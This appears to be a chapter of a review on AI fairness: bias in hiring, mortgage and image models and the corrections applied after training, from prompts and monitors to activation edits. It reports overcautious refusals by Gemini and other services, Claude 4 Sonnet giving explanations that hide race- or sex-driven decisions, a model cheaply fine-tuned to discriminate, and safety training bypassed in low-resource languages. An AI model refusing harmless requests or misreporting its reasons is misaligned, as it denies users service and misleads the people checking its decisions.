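The finding has held up on newer models, with one important exception. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on the 15 stereotypes with the most consistent results. It compared the answers models gave immediately with those they gave after reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering.

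| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the bias by more than two-thirds for Claude but had no effect for Llama. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. Reasoning did not similarly affect word associations unrelated to social groups. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when it lets a model identify that the task concerns a stereotype and then apply its earlier training.

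Two other studies have extended the test. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when researchers asked them directly, but in most indirect tests they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models on Dutch street slang and its standard equivalents, with reasoning kept to a minimum. All seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, tended to link the slang to names such as Mohamed and Samira, to varying degrees. Dutch participants, including those who used the slang themselves, made the same link in a reaction-time test, so part of the association may reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks that way.

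For anyone fine-tuning a hiring model, the format of the question matters most. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it chose between two, and the dialect study found that comparing texts side by side amplified bias. A recruiter who uses a model to rank applicants should test it on rankings, because a model that passes a test on one CV at a time may still show bias when it compares applicants.

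## What can be corrected once training is finished?

Post-processing is quick to set up and lets a developer change the fairness target without retraining, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Even customers of a closed model can correct prompts and outputs, while other post-processing methods need access to the model's internal calculations.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The simplest correction is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore race and sex. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that such instructions largely removed bias from a model's decisions about short, made-up cases. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions also work in more realistic hiring scenarios.

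The researchers took 111 real CVs of IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They asked each model for a yes or no answer on whether the employer should interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another ruled out both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same CVs.

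In the bare version of the task, the gap between Black and white candidates was about two percentage points or less in all four open models. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, as a real employer might. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. When the details were Meta's, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

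The gaps favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. Their cause is unknown. Praise for varied backgrounds in the text from Meta's careers page does not seem to explain them, because the bias was about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. Favouring Black candidates and women is still discrimination, because the law also protects white people and men.

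Asking the three commercial models for brief reasoning removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who read the reasoning would not have noticed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex on 63 CVs, and its explanations never mentioned either. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and listed her military background as a sign of discipline, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because of that background.

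These CVs came from one field, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in current models. But an instruction that works in a bare test can evidently fail once an employer adds its own text, so employers should test the full prompt they intend to use.

### Adding groups to image prompts

The common method for image generators is to add a demographic group to the user's prompt, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. Google's Gemini is the best-known case of added diversity going wrong.

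Google launched Gemini's image feature at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks it had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were also angry about its apparent refusal to draw white people. Google had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for prompts such as "football players", but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the model's weights or both.

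The mistake was aiming to show a range of people where this is historically false, as with German soldiers in 1943. The aim is sensible for images of football players. Raghavan names two exceptions to it: prompts that specify a group ("a Black teacher in a classroom") and prompts with a particular cultural or historical setting. The first is easy to detect, but detecting the second requires knowledge of history. No list of forbidden words will therefore cover it, and a language model that judges the context will sometimes be wrong.

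One proposal is to let users see and choose the target. In the system built by Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, a user can ask for equal shares of each group or for the proportions in, say, the US workforce. A language model looks up the figures, lists its sources and its confidence in them, and writes a separate prompt for each group. If 20% of doctors are Asian, 20 of 100 pictures come from the prompt "a doctor who is Asian". The system records the target, so anyone can compare it with the result:

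alignment error = sum over groups of (p_i − q_i)²

Here p_i is a group's share of the pictures and q_i is its target share, so the error is 0 when every group's share matches its target. If the target is a third each for light, medium and dark skin and the actual shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the error is 0.21.

Across 36 prompts, skin tones moved toward the chosen targets. The researchers measured skin tone, but workforce statistics count racial groups, so they could calculate the error only for targets set in skin tones. When the language model finds no reliable statistics and the user hasn't chosen a target, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types. This is risky because a request for Vikings could easily trigger the default and repeat Gemini's mistake.

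Prompt rewriting also depends on the image model following the new prompt. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, generated 1,000 headshots of healthcare workers with HiDream-O1-Image for each of three kinds of prompt. They sorted the people into 16 groups by sex, age and ethnicity. A neutral prompt produced only three of the groups, all young women. Telling the model to choose one of the 16 groups at random produced five, again all women. When ordinary software chose a group at random and named it in each prompt, all 16 appeared and 97.4% of the pictures matched the request. But when the prompts asked for three people with a specified mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities, only 21.9% matched.

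### Generating extra pictures and discarding some

If a model doesn't follow such prompts reliably, a developer can generate more pictures than necessary and throw some away. This is rejection sampling. Suppose a model draws 80% men and 20% women, and the target is an even split. The program keeps every picture of a woman and a random quarter of the pictures of men. From 100 pictures it keeps 20 of each, so it generates 2.5 pictures for each one it keeps. In general:

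pictures generated per picture kept = the largest value of q_i / p_i

Here q_i is a group's target share and p_i is the share the model produces by itself. In the example, the largest value is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the model drew only 2% women, the largest value would be 25.

The program needs the model's own proportions for that prompt to calculate what fraction to discard, and customers of a closed model usually don't have them. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the groups first. To return 50 pictures, for example, the program picks "man" or "woman" at random 50 times, with equal odds, then generates pictures until it can fill that list and discards the rest.

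They prove that the groups in the returned pictures then follow the target exactly, whatever the model's own proportions, provided that the model sometimes draws every group in the target. For a single picture, the expected number of generations is

sum over groups of q_i / p_i = 0.5/0.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.125

Not knowing the proportions therefore adds about 0.6 generations. In large batches, the average number of generations per picture falls towards 2.5, and they prove that no other exact method that starts without the proportions does meaningfully better.

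Exact matching takes many generations when a group is rare, so other versions stop when the match is close enough or when they reach a limit on generations. In a simulation with eight groups, an exact match needs at least 4.7 generations per output, but about two were enough for a close match.

The researchers then applied the method to the headshots made with prompts that named a group. To return an almost perfectly balanced set of 50 pictures, they had to generate about 3.1 pictures for each one returned with two image models and 5.1 with a third. For the three-person photographs, they had to generate about 12.

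Changing the prompt can reduce the number of discarded samples more than improving the filter does. Jiang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to invent patients from neighbourhoods with a given level of social vulnerability, but the neighbourhoods matched the requested level only about 35% of the time. To reach an exact balance, they had to generate 21 patients for each one kept. When they instead asked for patients from randomly chosen counties, without mentioning vulnerability, they had to generate only 1.7 for each one kept.

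The guarantee applies to the labels, which GPT-5.5 assigned in the picture experiments. Suppose a manual check finds that 95% of the pictures labelled "woman" and 10% of those labelled "man" show women. If the labels are evenly split, 52.5% of the pictures then show women. The developer can correct for this by aiming for 47% "woman" labels.

Rejection sampling, by design, doesn't change how the model depicts each group. If all the female doctors are young and smiling, discarding some of the images of men doesn't change that, and any gap in image quality between the groups remains. Neither rejection sampling nor random additions to a prompt can correct an unfair CV score.

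### Monitors that keep a running balance

A public image generator serves many users one picture at a time, so there is no batch to filter. A run-time monitor counts the outputs as they appear and intervenes when a group has been missing for too long.

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with business leaders from four ethnic groups, each of which must appear at least once in every 50 pictures. If the model draws only Asian leaders, the monitor leaves the first 47 prompts alone and then adds an instruction to each of the last three, asking for a white, a Latino and a Black leader. The sequence meets the target even though 94% of the pictures show one group. Requiring every group to appear in every four pictures would force an even rotation, but the monitor would then have to add instructions to nearly every prompt.

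The developer sets the target for a particular subject, and the monitor ignores prompts about other subjects or prompts that already name a group. This avoids part of the Gemini problem. Setting targets by subject also makes sense because bias varies by subject. When Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT for pictures of successful business leaders, it took about five pictures for both sexes to appear at least once. For poor people, it took between 13 and 20, because women were much rarer. The evidence for the monitor is thin. The paper's main example is a single sequence of pictures of overweight people, which looks more varied with the monitor than without it.

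Similar programs exist for yes-or-no decisions. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a program, called a shield, that overturns some of a model's decisions so that the measured bias stays below a limit after a fixed number of cases. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a later version that intervenes more gently. Suppose a model picks one man or one woman for each vacancy, and picks the man 60% of the time. The shield replaces some of the men with women, more often as the men's share grows. With the right settings, it eventually overturns one in six choices of a man, or 10% of all decisions, which gives an even split (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5).

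The method comes with a proof that the share converges to the target and that large departures from it become rare. But the general formula is very cautious. For a tolerance of ten percentage points either way, it guarantees a less than 5% chance of being outside the range only after about 12,000 decisions. In simulations the share settled much sooner, and the method can calculate the risk exactly for early decisions.

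The main objection to these shields is that an applicant's chances depend on who applied earlier. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the shields, gives an example in which the acceptance rate over the first 1,000 decisions is 50% for group A and 35% for group B. A shield could then allow rates of 50% and 72% over the next 1,000. The totals look balanced, but early applicants from group B have gained nothing, and later ones are about twice as likely to be accepted. This makes a running balance a poor way to make hiring fair, though it is harmless in image generation, where drawing a woman instead of a man deprives nobody of a job.

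### Separate thresholds for scores

When a model scores applicants, an employer can use a different pass mark for each group. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed this for classifiers in 2016. The screener described earlier, which selected 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, needed to select six more women to meet the four-fifths guideline. If its pass mark was 75 and six more women scored between 72 and 74, lowering the pass mark for women to 72 would select them. An employer with records of who was suitable could instead choose pass marks that give equal opportunity.

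There seems to be little published evidence on separate thresholds for language models, and there are reasons to doubt they would work well. A fixed adjustment works only if the bias is stable, but in Karvonen and Marks's tests the gap changed with the employer's text and how selective the job was. Pass marks that are right for one vacancy could overcorrect for another. Language models also tend to give round scores such as 75 and 80, so lowering a pass mark by one point may admit no additional applicants or many at once. The employer also has to know each applicant's group. A later section covers whether the law allows separate thresholds.

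### Steering a picture while it forms

People who run an image model themselves can intervene between the prompt and the finished picture. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) adds a term to the guidance formula that the program uses at each denoising step. In simplified form:

guided estimate = blank + w × (prompted − blank) + s × (woman − man)

The last bracket is the difference between the noise estimates for the prompts "woman" and "man". A positive s pushes the picture towards a woman and a negative s towards a man. For an even split, the program chooses the sign at random for each picture. Changing the target to 30% women only requires changing the odds. This method is slower because each step needs four noise estimates instead of two.

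Much like a run-time monitor, *FairGen* (2025) also tracks the images generated so far and adjusts the guidance to maintain the mix the user chooses. Customers of a closed image service can't use either method, since both require access to the denoising process.

### Removing race and sex from a language model's activations

A language model represents each token at each layer as a set of numbers called activations. Differences in race or sex often correspond to a consistent direction in these numbers. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions were unreliable, so they tried to neutralise those directions while the model was running.

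They first gave the model Tamkin's short made-up cases with names or descriptions that signal different groups, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after scaling so that a few large numbers don't dominate, gives a direction u of length 1. If r₁ and r₂ are the averages for white and Black people, the midpoint along that direction is

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

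The program then changes each activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose activations average 42 along this direction for white people and 40 for Black people. The program sets every token's value to the midpoint, 41, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting the value to zero would be a much larger change, and in early trials it left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The program makes this edit at every layer, for race and sex together.

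In the realistic hiring tests, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below one. It also helped when the CV had no name and only mentioned an alumni network, where deleting names would have made no difference. The unedited models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Although the researchers had derived the edit from entirely different cases, it removed most of this gap.

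The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column gives the share of candidates accepted in the realistic hiring task.

| Model | MMLU, before / after | Acceptance rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
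| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. The gaps for race and sex were each at most about 12 points, so treating everyone like the most favoured group would have raised the average by no more than that. The edit apparently also made the model less strict. The study did not measure whether the edited model still picks good candidates, so an employer would need to check this.

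Later work partly supports this idea. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also applied a race direction learned on one prediction task to other tasks. Racial bias fell significantly in seven of eight combinations. The researchers suspect that the method failed on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, because other details in the records correlate strongly with race. Most of the improvement came from reducing the direct effect of race rather than its effect through correlated details. In legal terms, the method therefore seems better suited to addressing direct discrimination than indirect discrimination.

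Simple edits also don't erase the information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested methods that shift a Llama-2 model's activations from one gender towards the other. A new classifier could identify the original gender from 78.1% of the unedited activations, but from 99.3% after the common method of adding a direction, because the edit left a trace that made the original gender easier to detect. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.3%, but it also made a classifier 6.7 points worse at identifying the person's profession. Moving activations to a midpoint is a different operation, but it also acts on one direction and may leave information in others.

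Editing can have odd effects on free text. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a model was supposed to counter the sentence "Boys are careless". After steering, it wrote that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility, which treats the sexes equally but extends the insult to everyone.

### What stays in the weights

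Smith and colleagues call prompt corrections a superficial patch, and the description also fits filters, monitors and activation edits. These corrections are usually separate from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

A model that makes fair decisions can be easy to turn into an unfair one. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white people. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names. Yet the difference between the two groups' activations grew through almost all the model's layers. Adding a strongly magnified version of this difference to certain middle layers turned nearly all the approvals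 for white applicants into refusals. Shifting Black applicants' activations in the opposite direction turned few refusals into approvals.

Magnifying a signal up to 40 times shows that the model can use race in its decisions, not that it normally does. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to anyone who publishes weights, the researchers trained the model to reject applicants with Black-associated names by changing fewer than 6,000 added weights, using 500 pairs of applications. This produced a large racial gap and cost less than a dollar. The result doesn't prove that the original model had a hidden bias, since a model that can read names can probably learn to discriminate by them.

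A provider can still require its customers to keep the correction. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, so a bank that switched off a required activation edit would breach that duty. This gives some protection when the provider knows its customers, but little when anyone can download the weights anonymously.

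## How well do the corrections work, and do they last?

Most of the corrections described so far reduce bias on the tests their developers chose. The published results don't support ranking them, because the studies use different models, prompts and measures, and some measurement errors are larger than the reported improvements. Corrections also tend to weaken when the task changes, and later training can undo them.

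### Errors in the attribute classifier

Suppose an image model draws 80% men and 20% women, and the attribute classifier is right 90% of the time for both sexes. Out of 100 pictures, it labels 72 of the men and 2 of the women as men. It therefore reports a split of 74/26, and the model looks fairer than it is. If p is the true share of women, and the classifier correctly labels a share a of the women and b of the men, then

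reported share of women = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, p = (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20, which is the true share.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung tested this in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023), using about 9,000 hand-labelled pictures from each of two face generators and 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of one generator's pictures. The measured share was 61.0% with a classifier that was about 97% accurate, and 53.2%, which looks almost balanced, with one that was 86% accurate. The correction brought both figures to within a percentage point of 64.2%.

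Errors of this size make it hard to compare methods. Papers on two later methods, one from Teo's group, had reported improvements of 0.32% and 0.75% over importance weighting, but the smallest measurement error for the two face generators was about 5% of the true value.

A classifier that is more accurate for one group than another can even reverse a ranking of models by fairness. The 86% classifier recognised 80.1% of the women and 91.9% of the men. By the formula above, a model that draws exactly 50% women would appear to draw 44%, while one that draws 58% would appear to draw 50%, so a researcher relying on this classifier would choose the wrong model. This reversal is calculated from the error rates; Teo and colleagues did not observe it. When they re-measured importance weighting, the larger group's share fell from 73.8% to 69.0%, rather than from 72.7% to 68.0% as first measured, so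 the method had helped.

The correction only works if the developer knows the classifier's error rates on the kind of picture being tested. Teo and colleagues measured their classifier's error rates on real photographs and found similar rates on generated faces, but the rates may differ for cartoons or paintings. The correction also magnifies random variation. With a classifier that is 90% accurate, the margin of error for 400 pictures grows from about 5 percentage points to about 6.

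Error rates can also differ within a group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2018 audit in which commercial classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. A single error rate for all women would have hidden how poorly the classifiers did on darker-skinned women. Vendors later reduced these gaps.

Classifiers now do well on clear cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three classifiers on 1,832 faces from two newer image models and found that they agreed closely on gender (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the faces came from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and faces from neutral prompts may be more ambiguous.

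Some generated images have no correct gender label because they show no person, several people or no visible face. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,000 images by hand for *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* and found that about one in eight were of this kind. One of the seven detectors they tested is meant to filter out unclear images, but it discarded 80.9% of the clear ones and overstated one model's bias by 26.95%.

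Small samples may explain part of that error. The bias score was the average over prompts of

|men − women| / (men + women)

A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.18 by chance with 20 pictures per prompt, but 0.38 if only four were left. Lyu and colleagues came much closer to the hand labels, within 0.47% to 1.23%, by removing pictures without exactly one clear face and then using CLIP to classify the rest.

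### Is unfairness an evaluation problem?

Measured gender bias would depend on the wording of the prompt even if the classifier were perfect. In the hand-labelled Stable Diffusion pictures, "A photo with the face of one person" produced 22.6% women, and "A photo with the face of a person" produced 54.8%.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that this kind of instability is the main obstacle to progress. They say researchers can't build on each other's results because a reported improvement may come from a different choice of prompts, sampling settings or scoring method.

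The experiment used one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The measure was how often stereotypical keywords appeared in texts about the worst-affected of the four religion and gender groups.

| Type of text | Worst group's rate | Result under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | Fail |
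| Continuation of a story | 23% | Fail |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% | Fail |
| Human resources memo | 4% | Pass |

The model would pass an audit that tested only memos but fail one that tested only stories. When the same prompts were repeated with different random seeds, the rate varied from 9.4% to 12.5%, so a borderline model could also pass or fail by chance.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title implies. Stories and memos are different uses of a model, and the model may really stereotype more in stories. If so, both auditors are right, and the developer still has a problem to fix. The rates also measure stereotyping, not unequal treatment. In the story test, the rates for all four groups exceeded 5%, and when the researchers combined the four types of text, the groups differed by at most about six percentage points on any measure.

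Vladimirova and colleagues sensibly propose that a "Fairness Card" accompany any claim that a model is fair. The card would state the prompts, groups, sampling settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals. A company could still choose prompts that flatter its model, but readers would see which ones it chose. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, and say they would consider the card less urgent if large studies found that results stayed stable across reasonable evaluation choices.

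### Bias in generated code

Tests can also miss bias because they are too simple. Researchers often test coding models by asking for a function made of if-statements, such as one that approves or rejects a loan. A biased model might write a line that rejects applicants of a certain race, which is easy to spot. Programmers are more likely to ask for a machine-learning pipeline, a program that trains a predictive model on past records. Bias can enter the pipeline through a list of input columns that includes "race".

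Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, compared the two tasks. They gave ten language models seven prediction problems, including creditworthiness, employee performance and reoffending, with a list of attributes that each program could use. Sensitive attributes appeared in 59.2% of cases for if-statements and 87.7% for pipelines. (The main text gives 58.7% and 88.3%.)

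The lists also contained irrelevant attributes, such as a person's favourite colour, but the models didn't simply include every column. Llama 3.3 used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes in its pipelines and only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones.

A general instruction to avoid bias had little effect on either pipelines or if-statements. Explicitly forbidding sensitive attributes and asking the model to think step by step worked best, but pipelines still contained more sensitive attributes than if-statements did. When asked whether finished code used a sensitive attribute, the models did about equally well on both kinds, so they could recognise the problem even though they often failed to avoid it.

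The difference between if-statements and pipelines grew when Llama had more non-sensitive attributes to choose from. With 5, it used sensitive attributes in 90% of if-statements and 95% of pipelines, and with 90, it used them in 20% and 93%. A test that used if-statements and a long list of attributes would therefore make the model look much safer than it is.

These percentages measure only the risk of discrimination, because the researchers didn't train the generated pipelines or check their predictions. They also counted city and region as sensitive in some tasks. But a lender would struggle to defend using ethnicity as an input under EU law, so 87.7% is worrying even without evidence about outcomes. The gap between simple and realistic tasks matches what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

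### Bias that remains hidden in a model

The best-known early warning that corrections can be superficial came from work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far it lay along the direction from "she" to "he". One correction set this value to zero for words such as "nurse", and another trained new embeddings that stored gender in a separate number.

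Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after correction. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gender-biased words to predict whether a word had originally leaned male or female. On the other 4,000, its accuracy was 88.9% with the first correction method and 96.5% with the second, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% before correction. Random guessing would give 50%.

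The corrections changed words' distances from "he" and "she" but hardly changed the distances between the words themselves. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A CV classifier built on these embeddings could still learn to prefer words associated with men.

The problem persists in current models, even though their representations are more complex. In the activation-steering experiments described earlier, gender was still easy to recover after simple edits to Llama-2.

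A model can retain recoverable information without discriminating, though. The danger is greatest when someone trains the model further on biased decisions, because the information needed to copy them is already in the model. For a model with fixed weights and a narrow use, its decisions are much better evidence of whether it discriminates than what a classifier can extract from its activations.

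### Does removing bias damage the model?

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) is one of the few direct comparisons of corrections at different stages. It covers five methods. Two of them, word swapping and dropout, train the model further, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. Two others remove information about gender or race from the model's internal representations. The fifth, Self-Debias, acts only while the model generates text. It prompts the model for discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt makes more likely.

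The table gives results on StereoSet, where 50% means no preference for stereotypes.

| Method | BERT, gender | GPT-2, gender | BERT, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Word swapping | 59.6% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Dropout | 60.7% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Repeated removal of directions (INLP) | 57.3% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Removal of a bias subspace (SentenceDebias) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 57.8% |
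| Self-Debias | 59.3% | 60.8% | 54.3% |

Only Self-Debias improved all three scores, and many of the changes are small. Word swapping, which helped BERT slightly, made GPT-2 worse.

A bias score can also improve because a correction has damaged the model. A model that picked sentences at random would score 50%, which is the ideal result. StereoSet therefore includes a nonsensical option, such as "our housekeeper is computer", to check that the model still picks meaningful sentences. Meade and colleagues found that reductions in bias often came with weaker language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether a correction had worked. However, they found little effect on the models' ability to perform other tasks after fine-tuning.

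The comparison also cast doubt on SEAT, a test that measures how closely a model's representations of gendered sentences match stereotypes. Before any correction, GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT but a clear bias toward stereotypes on StereoSet.

Later experiments show that bias corrections don't always damage a model. The reinforcement learning that Reddy and colleagues applied to Phi-2 and the fairness constraint that Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues put on a reward model both reduced bias with no measured loss of accuracy. But a correction can preserve accuracy and still have other side effects. The activation edit for Mistral Small barely changed the model's general knowledge score but made it accept fewer job candidates.

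### Do corrections to a pretrained model reach the final use?

Correcting a pretrained model once may not benefit everyone who builds on it. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that such corrections didn't reliably improve a model's behaviour after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data looked more promising. Pretraining still had an effect, though, since simply changing how often certain words or groups occurred together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective once the model had been pretrained.

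But a correction can survive further fine-tuning, even if a developer can't count on it. The earlier paper *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned language models with an explicit objective to reduce bias, replaced their final layer, and fine-tuned them again for another task without any correction. The first correction could still reduce bias in tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies.

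Most people now adapt language models with prompts, which makes the original weights more important. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found a strong correlation between a model's original bias and its bias on prompted tasks, even when the model was prompted to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested more groups, tasks and prompting methods and also found that bias carried over. This makes sense because a prompt doesn't change the weights, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite them.

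The two sets of results are compatible. A company that uses a model through prompts should expect to inherit its biases and may benefit from corrections to the original model. A company that fine-tunes the model may lose those corrections and has to test the result. However, a correlation between the original bias and the bias in use doesn't prove that removing the first would remove the second.

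### Later training and compression

A model may be trained several more times after a fairness correction, for example to improve its coding or add a company's own documents. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. That training concerned dangerous requests, not fairness, but developers use similar techniques for both.

The experiments at Meta, where ordinary preference training made a model less even-handed, provide more direct evidence. Deliberately reversing a correction can also take little effort, as the Bank of England researchers' mortgage experiment showed. A developer should therefore rerun the fairness tests after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to fairness.

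Bias from pretraining may outlast its correction. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study suggesting that this bias persists through fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a stereotype appears in many contexts in the pretraining data, while the correction is brief and covers relatively few.

Compression could also remove a correction. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory. Suppose a correction raises a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the compressed version stores only one decimal place. Both values become 0.5, so that part of the correction disappears. Real compression methods are more sophisticated, and a correction spread over millions of weights might largely survive. An adapter trained with QLoRA is partly protected because it learns to work with weights that are already compressed, but compressing the combined model again could still alter the correction.

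Distillation trains a smaller or faster model to imitate another. If a company corrects its large model but distils the small one from an earlier, uncorrected version, the small model will lack the correction. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes that distilled image models also have bias issues. There is much less evidence on whether compression undoes fairness corrections than on whether further training does, so the safest approach is to test the exact version that customers will use.

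### Bias that moves to another group, language or outcome

A correction can reduce bias on the tested characteristic while leaving bias on others unchanged or making it worse, as Shen and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion. The target therefore has to include every characteristic that matters.

Combinations of attributes quickly become difficult to measure. Two sexes, four racial categories and two age groups make 16 combinations, so equal proportions would give each a 6.25% share. In a test of 400 pictures, the margin of error for each share is about 2.4 percentage points, so the developer can't distinguish a group that appears 5% of the time from one that appears 7% of the time. Adding religion and disability would multiply the number of combinations again. Smith and colleagues found that automated audits of image models usually combine only gender and race.

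Portraits also don't show bias in how models depict people interacting. Smith and colleagues describe prompts such as "boy feeding woman", for which models tend to draw a woman feeding a boy. A model could draw every group in exactly the right proportion and still make this mistake.

A model can also be biased in which questions it refuses to answer. Suppose a chatbot answers all 100 questions it receives about Christians, with stereotypes in 5 answers. It then refuses 40 of 100 questions about Muslims and gives stereotyped answers to 3 of the other 60. An auditor who ignores refusals would find a rate of 5% for both groups, although people asking about Muslims are much less likely to get an answer. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found different refusal rates by gender, religion, nationality and sexual orientation. Their own experiment produced almost no refusals, so the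 problem depends on the model and the prompts. Smith and colleagues give an example involving disability, in which an image service returned a content policy warning when asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder.

A correction that works in one language may not work in another. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that people could get round safety training by asking in a language with little training data. Translating an English test isn't enough to check for this problem. In one widely used knowledge test, 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge, and a model tuned to translated tests may learn mainly Western concepts. A hiring company in Poland should test its model with Polish CVs and names, and cover the groups that face discrimination there.

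### What do the corrections cost?

The costs fall at different times. Fine-tuning is expensive once, while filtering outputs adds a cost to every picture.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost at each use | Measured side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies in pretraining | 59% more data in one experiment | None | Slower learning of some grammar |
| Alignment loss for Stable Diffusion | 384 processor-hours | None | Larger quality gap between men and women in a later test |
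| Weight editing | Under a minute per edit | None | Can change professions that nobody listed |
| Activation edit for language models | Averaging activations over example cases | A small calculation at every layer | General knowledge score 0.1 to 3.7 points lower |
| Extra guidance for image models | None | Four noise estimates per step instead of two | Slower generation |
| Discarding surplus pictures | None | About three to five pictures generated for each one returned | None on the pictures kept |

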